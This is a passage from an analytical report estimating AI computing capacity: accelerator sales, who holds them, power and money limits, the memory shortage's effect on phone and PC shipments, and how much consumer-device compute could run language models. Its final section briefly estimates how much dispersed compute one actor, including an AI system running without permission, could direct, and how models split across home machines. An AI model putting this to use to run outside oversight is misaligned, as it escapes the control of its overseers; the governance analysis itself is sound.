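| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Total sold by year end (million H100e) | Growth in yearly sales | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 | | |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.1-fold | 4.4-fold |
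| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 | about 2.5-fold | about 2.9-fold |

The early growth rates are too high because the data exclude everything sold before 2022, which inflates the total's growth in 2023, and include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. For NVIDIA and Google alone, sales grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and the total grew 3.6-fold. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives growth of 2.7-fold in additions and threefold in the total, slightly above the table's rounded figures.

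The January 2026 headline of "more than 15 million" H100e is compatible with the later figure of 20 million because the January data stopped at about October 2025, while the later figure runs to the end of December.

Growth has since slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published on October 29, 2026, estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 3.3 figure averages 2023 with the slower years around it. Epoch AI also sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, when the data ended in July. The 2.5-fold rate is still slightly above an older Epoch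 AI estimate of 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which covered only NVIDIA's chips.

Growth rates measured over short periods are misleading here, as they are in the Steam survey. Epoch AI reports that TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. They were about 0.8 million a year earlier, so they grew 2.5-fold over the year, in line with the whole market.

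If sales grew at a constant rate for many years, the stock would grow at that rate too. After a slowdown, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. With retirements ignored, next year's growth follows from three numbers:

growth of the stock = 1 + (last year's sales ÷ current stock) × growth of sales

For 2026 that gives growth of 1 + (13 ÷ 20) × 2.5, or about 2.6-fold, and a total of about 52 million H100e at the end of the year. Multiplying the 20 million by 3.3 would give 66 million, which is 27% too many after one year. Over four years, using 3.3 when the correct factor is 2.5 makes the result about three times as large.

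Comparisons with consumer devices also need to match new devices with new devices and stocks with stocks. The computing power of a year's new phones grows by about 29% in 2026, compared with 150% for a year's new accelerators. The stock of gaming cards grows by about 40% in 2026, compared with 160% for the stock of accelerators. Comparing the recent doubling of generative-AI phones in use with the growth of accelerator sales would mix the two measures and make phones appear to be nearly keeping up.

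Comparisons of memory bandwidth need a different growth rate from comparisons of arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the memory bandwidth of the world's accelerators grows 4.1-fold a year, while their arithmetic speed grows 3.4-fold.

### Chips that are not yet running

An accelerator does no computing between its sale and the day a data center switches it on. NVIDIA often books the revenue when it ships to a server manufacturer, which still has to build and deliver the server. In a deliberately exaggerated hypothetical that SemiAnalysis gave in 2023, NVIDIA books a sale in July and the cloud company CoreWeave can't rent out the server until November. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it reported installation "within weeks".

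Because sales grow so fast, even a short delay between sale and operation substantially reduces the share of capacity in use. With a lag of one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. With a lag of two quarters, 12 million were. At the end of 2026, about 41 million of 52 million would be operating with a one-quarter lag, and 33 million with a two-quarter lag.

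A constant lag between chip sales and operation lowers the level of operating capacity without changing its growth rate, but a lengthening lag also slows growth. If the lag grew from one quarter to two within a year, operating capacity would only double while sales grew 2.5-fold. This could happen if power supply fell behind chip production. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. No public count of such chips exists, so the two-quarter figure is a sensible low case.

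The data-center figure of 41 million H100e is close to the combined peak performance of the phones, PCs and gaming cards counted so far, which is about 42 million H100e. The two pools are therefore nominally about equal in late 2026, before any reduction for what consumer devices can do in practice.

### Who holds the capacity

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. To estimate these shares, Epoch AI starts with NVIDIA's statements that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data-center revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's equipment spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of NVIDIA's data-center sales from 11% to about 13% after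 this check, because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower figure. It also adds the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Computing power in use (million H100e) | 90% interval |
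|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. The rest ran recommendation systems, other companies' models and cloud customers' work. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, partly because the company took a larger share of the world's supply, so its growth overstates how fast that supply is growing.

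Data-center capacity is also geographically concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Inspectors could visit all of these sites in a few months. Since 2022, 72% of all AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Why the growth could continue

Spending plans for 2026 support a growth rate of about 2.5. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four companies spent in 2025.

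Epoch AI estimates that the computing power each dollar buys grows about 30% a year over the long run. At that rate, 80% more spending would raise sales of computing power 2.3-fold. The gain per dollar was larger in 2025, when spending rose 70% and additions of computing power grew 2.7-fold. The companies had probably shifted their budgets toward chips, and Blackwell was a big step up from the H100. If the gain were as large in 2026, 80% more spending would mean 2.9-fold growth.

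NVIDIA's results are consistent with this. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, about 93% of it from data centers. Revenue roughly doubled, and at 30% more computing power per dollar, that means the computing power sold grew 2.6-fold. The remaining 7% of revenue, about $8 billion, came from gaming cards, professional graphics, and chips for cars and robots, so NVIDIA's data-center revenue was over 13 times its revenue from everything else.

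Orders extend beyond 2026. CFO Dive reported in August that every major cloud company had ordered NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems and that Amazon's cloud business would receive 2 million more NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in a single quarter. That is more than the $20 billion it earned from AI chips in all of 2025.

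The largest figure in circulation, more than $3 trillion, is weaker evidence. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) relies on a Bloomberg count that includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The commitments show that the five companies expect to need the capacity for a long time, but the total is a poor measure of growth from one year to the next.

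Demand seems strong enough to fill the new data centers. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the world's capacity to produce them. Epoch AI calls this comparison highly uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are, and a switch to smaller models would reduce the capacity needed. Rental prices are more direct evidence of demand. The hourly price of renting a data-center chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would be odd if capacity were idle.

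### What could slow it

Power is the most visible limit. OpenAI's data centers drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kW per H100e. At that ratio, the roughly 32 million H100e sold in 2026 would need about 36 GW, seven times New York City's average consumption. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. These rates imply about 40% more computing power per watt each year, which would lower the requirement to around 26 GW, though supplying that would still mean finishing many substations and turbines within a year.

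Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. The supply of processor dies did not limit production. Manufacturers can make more HBM by switching factory lines from ordinary memory, but this leaves less memory for phones and PCs.

Money may limit growth before either of these does. Capital spending takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies, and The Next Web reports that Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in. Outside investors are filling part of the gap. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a plan with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 GW of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went toward a single gigawatt for Anthropic. At that price, 20 GW would cost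 $700 billion, and lenders will want revenue to match.

The size of the economy matters more the longer the growth lasts. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To keep sales growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise by 60–90% a year, depending on how quickly chips improve. After two more years at that pace, spending would reach roughly 2.5–3.5% of world output. The cloud companies have increased spending by 70–80% two years in a row, so another year looks feasible, but three or four seem unlikely unless AI adds a great deal to economic growth. Sustaining 3.3-fold growth would be harder still, because spending would have to more than double every year.

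The stock would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If chips provided 30% more computing power per dollar, the same spending would add about 42 million H100e in 2027 to the 52 million already sold, an increase of 80%.

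## Adjusting shipment forecasts for the memory shortage

Data-center accelerators and consumer devices use memory from the same factories, and since late 2025 there has not been enough for both. IDC expects makers to ship about a quarter fewer phones and PCs in 2027 than in 2025. Most of the missing phones are cheap ones that could not have run much AI, so the forecast growth of the dispersed pool should be cut by a smaller fraction. Yearly sales of AI-capable phones and PCs will more likely stay flat than fall.

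### One memory supply for both pools

An HBM chip is a stack of DRAM chips, so both kinds of memory start on similar production lines. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the business, and Chinese suppliers such as CXMT compete with them. Memory makers earn more from AI customers than from phone companies, so they serve AI customers first. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that multiyear supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. The estimate covers DRAM and NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives.

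HBM alone would not account for half. The roughly 32 million H100e sold in 2026 need about 2.6 billion GB of HBM, at 80 GB each. The year's phones and PCs need about 13 billion GB of DRAM, if phones average 8 GB and PCs 16 GB. But HBM uses more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, and AI servers also need ordinary memory and solid-state drives.

The memory in one H100 would equip ten phones with 8 GB each. Those ten phones have a combined peak speed of 0.18 H100e, so the accelerator has more than five times as much peak speed per gigabyte. Its advantage is smaller per unit of factory capacity, but it probably doesn't disappear. Moving memory from phones to accelerators therefore tends to raise the world's total computing power while slowing the growth of the dispersed pool. Some of the memory is temporarily in neither pool because it is in accelerators that don't have power yet.

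### How the shortage reaches a phone or laptop

IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts the rise in memory costs at about 350% in a year, which means that memory costs 4.5 times as much as before. Counterpoint Research estimates that memory's share of the cost of a cheap phone's parts rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 54%. The two figures agree closely:

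1. Out of every $100 of parts in 2025, memory cost $20 and everything else $80.
2. At 4.5 times the price, the same memory costs $90.
3. The parts now cost $170, and memory makes up 53% of that.

The parts for a cheap phone would therefore cost 70% more even if nothing else had become more expensive. Processors and small electronic components have also risen in price.

A maker can raise a device's price, fit less memory or drop the model. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) gives the example of a phone with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage whose successor may have 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. But at 4.5 times the earlier price per gigabyte, even 8 GB of memory costs three times as much as 12 GB did.

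Many makers of the cheapest devices have therefore stopped selling them. IDC argues that neither a $150 phone nor a $400 laptop makes financial sense at current memory prices. Makers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, but shipments in that range fell almost 60% year over year in the second quarter of 2026 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026).

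PC prices have also risen. According to IDC figures in Brecher's *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*, the worldwide average is up 34.8% in the fourth quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and IDC expects a further 15.7% rise in 2027. Windows laptops in North America cost 60.5% more than a year ago. Some bargains remain because makers and shops still have older stock. Faisal (2026), in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*, mentions laptops with 16 GB of memory for under $500, but IDC doubts that buyers will see such deals in late 2027, when that stock has run out. Shop prices will therefore keep rising for some time after memory costs stop rising.

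### How the forecasts changed

In December 2025, IDC's most pessimistic scenarios for 2026 were a high single-digit decline in PC shipments and a decline of up to 5% in phone shipments, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. By February, IDC's main forecasts for both markets were worse than these scenarios. The two early PC forecasts in the table come from Ubrani and Reith's *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* (2026), and the latest one comes from TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Counterpoint's forecast comes from GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

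| Forecast and date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, IDC, November 2025 | −2.4% | | |
| PCs, IDC, March 2026 | −11.3% | about flat | rebound |
| PCs, IDC, December 2026 | −13.9% (255 million) | −11.2% (227 million) | +4.0% |
| Phones, IDC, February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| Phones, IDC, May 2026 | −13.9% | | |
| Phones, IDC, August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% | |
| Phones, IDC, December 2026 | −14.0% (1.09 billion) | −12.6% (953 million) | +3.1% (982 million) |
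| Phones, Counterpoint Research, November 2026 | about −14% | −6% | +6% |

The forecasts for 2027 changed more than those for 2026. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, IDC's February figures implied 89 in 2027, and its December figures imply 75. For PCs, the number fell from 89 to 76.

Between August and December, IDC raised its 2026 phone forecast by about 35 million, mainly because it now expects makers to ship some of 2027's phones early. Over the same months, it cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The combined forecast for the two years therefore fell by nearly 40 million phones. In October, IDC noted that some makers had raised their production plans because they expected parts to become scarcer in 2027. It warned that unsold phones could pile up if demand stayed weak.

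PC makers shipped machines early around the start of 2026, before memory prices rose further. Shipment figures include devices once they enter distribution, so they count unsold phones in warehouses. An estimate of the installed base should average forecasts over two or three years, because a single year's shipments can mostly reflect stockpiling.

Quarterly results have been as bad as the forecasts or worse. Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest drop on record. In spring, IDC expected the decline in PC shipments to reach 20% by the fourth quarter. It had already reached 20% by early October (Hale, 2026, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*).

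IDC and Counterpoint Research nearly agree on phone shipments in 2026 but differ on 2027. Counterpoint expects 2027 shipments to be 81% of the 2025 level, while IDC expects 75%, so a projection should allow for both. Neither firm expects a full recovery in 2028. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) gives IDC's 2028 forecast as 982 million phones, 22% below 2025. A 4.0% rebound would bring PC shipments to about 236 million, 20% below 2025.

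### Do fewer phones mean fewer AI-capable phones?

IDC breaks its forecast down by price:

| Phones shipped (millions) | 2025 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 533 | about 180 | −353 |
| $200 and above | 734 | 773 | +39 |
| All | 1,267 | 953 | −314 |

In the forecast, shipments of phones under $200 fall by more units than total phone shipments do, so shipments of phones above $200 rise by about 5%. If the forecast holds, the drop will be almost entirely in phones without a fast neural processor or much memory.

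Part of the 5% rise comes from higher prices, because IDC expects major brands to raise theirs by 10–30%. A phone that cost $160 in 2025 and costs $208 in 2027 moves from the first row to the second even if its chip is the same. IDC counted more than 360 million phones under $150 in 2025, which leaves up to about 170 million between $150 and $200. If every price rose by a third, all of those would cost more than $200 in 2027. The right comparison would then be between the 773 million phones above $200 in 2027 and about 907 million above $150 in 2025, a fall of 15%. The like-for-like change is probably between −15% and +5%.

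Rising average prices can also mislead. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 50% from about $455 in 2025. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average can rise because the same phone costs more or because cheap phones make up a smaller share of sales. For a rough estimate of each effect, suppose phones under $200 averaged $130 in 2025 and the rest therefore averaged about $690. If both prices stayed fixed and only the number of phones in each group changed, the overall average would rise to about $585, so the change in mix explains more than half of the increase. The average phone sold in 2027 will have a better chip mainly because fewer people buy cheap phones, and those who still buy expensive ones may get nothing extra for the higher price.

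A $200 threshold is also too low to identify AI-capable phones. Counterpoint Research's finding that nearly all phones above $400 wholesale qualify suggests looking at the more expensive part of the market, and three other breakdowns of the forecasts do so indirectly:

- **Operating system.** IDC expects iPhone shipments to slip by 2.8% in 2027, to 247 million, while Android shipments fall by 15.8%. Android phones account for about 90% of the units lost that year.
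- **Region.** Shipments fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa in 2027 but by only 4.5% in Western Europe, where expensive phones make up more of the market and buyers can often pay in installments.
- **The most expensive market.** In North America, 60% of phones shipped in the first quarter of 2026 cost more than $800. IDC (2026) forecast in May that shipments there would fall by 6.3% that year, less than half the worldwide decline.

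All three suggest that sales of expensive phones will shrink slightly. Shipments of AI-capable phones could still hold steady if neural processors keep spreading to cheaper models. If generative-AI phones kept the 45% share that Counterpoint Research expects for 2026, they would account for 429 million of the 953 million phones IDC forecasts for 2027. Matching the 486 million of 2026 would take a 51% share. Counterpoint's figures show the share rising nine points in 2026, so a further six in 2027 is plausible, but the cost of memory will make it harder. Counterpoint estimates that memory now makes up nearly half the component cost of phones that sell for $400 to $600 wholesale, the range just above the price at which most phones qualify as generative-AI phones. A flat 486 million is a reasonable central value for 2027, with 429 million as the low case.

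### The same test for PCs

PCs need a different test because IDC's published figures don't divide them by price in the same way. The calculation also has to use one firm's total throughout. IDC's figures imply 296 million PCs in 2025, while Gartner's imply 251 million. Dividing Gartner's count of AI PCs by IDC's total would make the AI share look too low, so it is safer to apply IDC's percentage changes to Gartner's total:

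1. Gartner's 251 million PCs in 2025, reduced by 13.9%, give 216 million in 2026.
2. A further 11.2% reduction gives 192 million in 2027.
3. The working estimate of 90 million AI PCs in 2026 is 42% of that year's market.
4. Selling 90 million again in 2027 would take 90 ÷ 192, or 47%.

AI PCs' share of PC sales must rise from 42% to 47% to keep the number sold from falling. If the share stayed at 42%, makers would sell 81 million in 2027. Gartner expects it to stay below half until 2028, which limits 2027 sales to about 96 million. As with phones, the best central estimate is that sales stay flat.

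The forecast for the whole market matters more for PCs than for phones. TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026) forecasts that laptop shipments will fall by only a low single-digit percentage. If total PC shipments fell by 3%, a 42% share would give 88 million AI PCs, and a share just under half would give 105 million. Desktops, which TrendForce's forecast leaves out, may explain part of the gap between the two firms' forecasts, but they are too small a part of the market to explain most of it.

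Some of the cheapest PCs are AI-capable, so losing them reduces AI-capable shipments too. Every new Mac, including the low-cost MacBook Neo, has a neural processor. IDC (2026) raised its laptop forecast in June because the Neo sold better than expected, and it thinks competition from Apple is keeping some other cheap laptops on sale. Price is therefore a weaker guide to AI capability in PCs than in phones. Gartner's definition of an AI PC is also loose enough to include cheap laptops that run language models poorly.

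### Less memory per device and longer use

A shipment forecast also doesn't account for changes in the devices themselves. Cutting a phone's memory from 12 to 8 GB doesn't slow its neural processor, so its H100e rating stays the same. The phone can still run a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 7-billion-parameter model becomes much harder to fit alongside the operating system and other apps.

The effect on PCs could be larger. Tech Newsday notes that the industry is promoting AI PCs, which need 16 GB or more, just as memory has become scarce. A laptop cut to 8 GB would lose Microsoft's Copilot+ label but would still count as an AI PC under Gartner's definition. According to IDC, less memory limits which models a PC can run and how much text they can handle. A forecast should therefore state how many devices have enough memory for a given model, as well as how many have a neural processor.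 Buyers are also shifting toward expensive devices, which usually have more memory. This partly offsets the cuts, but no published figures show which effect is larger.

When people keep devices longer, more remain in use, which can offset a fall in shipments. If makers ship a quarter fewer phones but each lasts a third longer, the number in use eventually settles at the same level, because 0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1. For a phone that would have lasted four years, a third longer is about 16 months. IDC reports that many buyers are already keeping their devices longer as prices rise, but it does not say how much longer.

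When people keep their phones longer, AI-capable phones stay in use for longer, but owners of older phones also put off buying their first AI-capable one. The postponed purchases matter more at first because most phones in use are older types. Makers have shipped more than a billion phones a year, but only about a billion generative-AI phones in total. Retirements of generative-AI phones will become important only toward the end of the decade, when longer use will start to make the pool of these phones larger than it would otherwise be.

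Second-hand sales also keep phones in use. Mobile News' *350 million secondary devices to disappear from global supply* (2026) reports IDC's Francisco Jeronimo warning that the used-phone market could face a severe shortage over the next three years. Demand is growing, but falling sales of new phones will leave fewer old ones to resell. A flagship resold to a second owner should stay in the count of phones in use. An estimate that drops every phone when its first owner replaces it will be too low, and the error will be larger than usual during a shortage.

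### When the shortage might end

IDC expects memory to stay scarce through 2027 and supply to improve in the second half of 2028, when new factories start production. It expects phone prices to peak in the second quarter of 2028 and then fall slowly. TrendForce is more optimistic and expects memory prices to stabilize in 2027 and drop in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026). Gangwar, however, mentions industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

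The firms disagree less about the number of devices in 2027 than these dates suggest. Even if memory prices stopped rising at the start of the year, memory would cost several times as much as in 2025, and a cheap phone would still be hard to sell at a profit. TrendForce also thinks the prices of NAND and LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, could fall earlier, partly because phone makers are cutting production. This drop would result from weak phone sales and would mostly help budget phones.

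IDC has pushed back its expected date for memory relief twice, which favors the later date. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilize by mid-2027, much as TrendForce does now. By spring, IDC saw no meaningful relief before the end of 2027, and in December it moved the date to the second half of 2028. Recent prices don't yet support TrendForce's date either. IDC reported that memory costs rose by a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2026, after increases of 50–100% in earlier quarters, but it expects a rise of 20–30% in the fourth. Still, a firm that has repeatedly been too optimistic can overcorrect, as IDC did with its August forecast for phones in 2026. A projection for consumer devices could use IDC's date as the central case and TrendForce's as the high case.

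Sales may stay low even if demand from AI companies weakens. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC doubts PC sales would rebound in that case. Several of its other findings point the same way:

- AI customers have signed supply agreements that run for several years, and much of the new capacity in 2028 will go to AI and servers first.
- Other components have become more expensive too, and phone makers increasingly regard the higher costs as permanent.
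- IDC does not expect PC prices to return to 2025 levels, and it thinks that higher prices will reduce demand over the long term.
- Owners are getting used to replacing their devices less often.

IDC also expects phone shipments to remain below their 2025 level through 2030, the end of its forecast.

The arguments about supply would be weaker in a real AI slump. AI customers have secured half of capacity, and if they gave up even part of it, memory makers would have to find other buyers and prices would probably fall fast. The arguments about demand would still hold. Someone who has learned to keep a laptop for six years won't necessarily go back to replacing it after four. GeekRadar points out that bringing back a $150 phone would also require a maker willing to order the parts and shops willing to stock it. Makers of expensive phones and laptops could respond sooner, because they only have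 to put more memory into devices they already sell. Cheaper memory could therefore let new devices run larger AI models long before it increases the number of devices sold.

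## Estimating how much of the dispersed pool could run AI work

The phones, PCs and gaming cards counted so far have a combined peak performance of about 42 million H100e, roughly as much as the data-center accelerators now running. Only about half a million H100e of that could do useful work with a language model of around 30 billion parameters. A single actor could probably direct a few hundred H100e, and several thousand at most.

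Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, left open how much computing power people could pool from consumer graphics cards, and said that governance debates would benefit from an estimate. Peak compute gives one after four discounts:

usable compute = peak compute × share in devices that hold a useful model × share of time free × share of speed left after losses × share that one actor could direct

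The last factor matters only for questions about one actor, such as a training project or an AI system running without permission. An estimate of how much AI people could run on their own machines can omit it.

### Which devices hold a useful model

People can disagree about how capable a model must be to count as useful, but Epoch AI has measured what one gaming card can run. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) compares the best open-weight models that fit on NVIDIA's top gaming card with the best models of any kind. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to each group's top scores and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

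| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a mix of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | people's votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored seven months earlier.

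Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The lag on LM Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, may be closer to everyday experience. A lag of six to twelve months corresponds to 7 to 14 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, where the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and its much stronger o3 are about 10 points apart.

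The study's limit on model size rose from about 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 to 40 billion on the RTX 5090 because memory grew from 24 to 32 GB. Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for software. AI agents often need much longer texts because they work through a task in many steps. For 20,000 tokens, Epoch AI's cache figure is about 16 GB, which lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11 billion on the RTX 4090. These cache sizes are generous. Llama 3 70B needs only 2.7 GB for 8,000 tokens, and models with similarly compact caches would leave more room for parameters.

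Newer but weaker evidence suggests that models of a given capability are still shrinking. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after that model's release. He compared them on only one benchmark, the programming test HumanEval. His figure of a 450-fold reduction in size also implies that GPT-4o has about 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

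*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analyzed more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that the size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in early 2025, so the result mostly describes 2024. The paper also tracked the 25th percentile of size among models that reached the score, rather than the smallest such model, so the figure can fall simply because people upload more small models.

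If the 6-to-12-month lag holds, a single gaming card will run a model that matches the leading models of December 2026 between June and December 2027. If Tunguz's 23-month lag holds, a phone will do so in late 2028. Both dates may be too early. The limit on model size rose by more than 40% during Epoch AI's study, but NVIDIA may not release another gaming generation until 2028. Until then, nearly all the progress has to come from better small models.

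The first factor depends heavily on the size chosen:

| 4-bit model | Devices that can hold it | Their peak compute | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | nearly all | about 42 million H100e | nearly 100% |
| 20 billion | gaming cards with 16 GB or more, large-memory machines | 7.8 million H100e | 19% |
| 30 billion | gaming cards with 24 GB or more, large-memory machines | 2.9 million H100e | 7% |
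| 120 billion | machines with at least 96 GB of unified memory | 0.065 million H100e | 0.2% |

The shares are weighted by speed because the devices with the most memory tend to be fast. For example, the 5% of gaming cards with 24 GB or more supply 15% of all gaming cards' compute. Laptops with 32 GB of ordinary memory can also hold a 30-billion-parameter model, though nobody publishes how many there are. If a quarter of AI PCs had 32 GB, they would add 0.8 million H100e.

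The 30-billion row is the best central case because Epoch AI measured the lag for models of about that size. It gives a share of 7%, with a range of 4% to 20%. The low end allows for Steam users owning better cards than other people. The high end also counts 16 GB cards and the larger laptops.

### How much of the time they are free

The eight idle hours a day that Xue and colleagues assume are a third of the day. An earlier paper from the same group, Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues' *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025), says smartphones are idle at least 75% of the time, because people use them for three to six hours a day. The lower figure is the better guide because Xue and colleagues consider only devices that are available while charging, which excludes an idle phone running on battery in someone's pocket.

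Heat and operating-system rules limit how much AI work a phone can do, even while it is charging. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes using an iPhone 17 Pro to adapt a 3-billion-parameter model to the phone's owner. Training on a history of 405 records used about half a battery charge, and heat limited how long the phone could keep training. The operating system also allows training on the graphics processor only while the app is open on the screen, so the phone can't train in the background overnight.

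None of these papers has data on gaming PCs. An owner who switches the PC off after an evening's play might leave it on and unused for two or three hours a day, or about 10% of the time. One who leaves it on might make it available 75% of the time or more, but the cost of electricity is a reason not to. Running an RTX 5090 at full power for eight hours uses 4.6 kWh, which costs about 90 cents a night at 20 cents per kWh. A reasonable central estimate is that a gaming PC is available a third of the time, with a range of 10% to 75%.

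### Speed on one machine

Data-center accelerators also run below their peak speed, so the third factor should include only the additional shortfall on consumer devices. The fairest test is to run the same model on both. One example is a 30-billion-parameter model at 0.54 bytes per parameter, with 2.7 GB of cache per conversation and 2 GB reserved for software.

1. The model takes up 16.2 GB. That leaves room for 5 conversations on an RTX 5090 and 22 on an H100.
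2. To write one token for every conversation, the RTX 5090 reads 16.2 + 5 × 2.7 = 29.7 GB, which takes 16.6 milliseconds. The H100 reads 75.6 GB in 22.6 milliseconds.
3. The RTX 5090 can therefore write at most about 300 tokens a second in total, and the H100 about 975.
4. The ratio is 0.31, compared with 0.42 for peak speed, so the gaming card keeps 73% of its rated value.

The RTX 4090 does worse, keeping only 29% of its rated value, because it has room for only two conversations and so is limited to 93 tokens a second. Across all gaming cards with 24 GB or more, about half of the rated value remains.

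Phones can take part if the model is small, but they lose far more of their peak capacity. A billion phones have a peak of 17.7 million H100e. If each is free a third of the time and uses 1/32 of its matrix unit while writing a single reply, together they do about 0.2 million H100e of actual arithmetic.

### Splitting a model across machines

When machines in different homes each hold part of a model, network delay slows a conversation more than limited bandwidth does. If three gaming cards split a dense 70-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form, each card passes on 8,192 numbers per token. At 2 bytes each, that is 16 KB, which takes about 3 milliseconds to send on a 5 MB/s uplink. Each message might also take 50 milliseconds to travel. The three trips would then add about 160 milliseconds to the 35 that the cards spend reading the model, reducing the speed from 29 tokens a second to about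 5.

The group can regain much of the lost output by handling many conversations at once. While one token is in transit, the cards work on others. The uplink could carry about 300 tokens a second, so total output could stay high even though each user waits. However, the cards need spare memory to hold each conversation's cache, and one card that disconnects interrupts every conversation.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes one early working system, which divided a model of 75.8 billion parameters among three machines linked over the public internet. The model refines a whole passage on each trip through the machines instead of writing one token per trip, which avoids most of the network delay. But the machines used data-center chips, and the tests with large models measured how fast the system could serve, not the quality of its text.

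### Training over the internet

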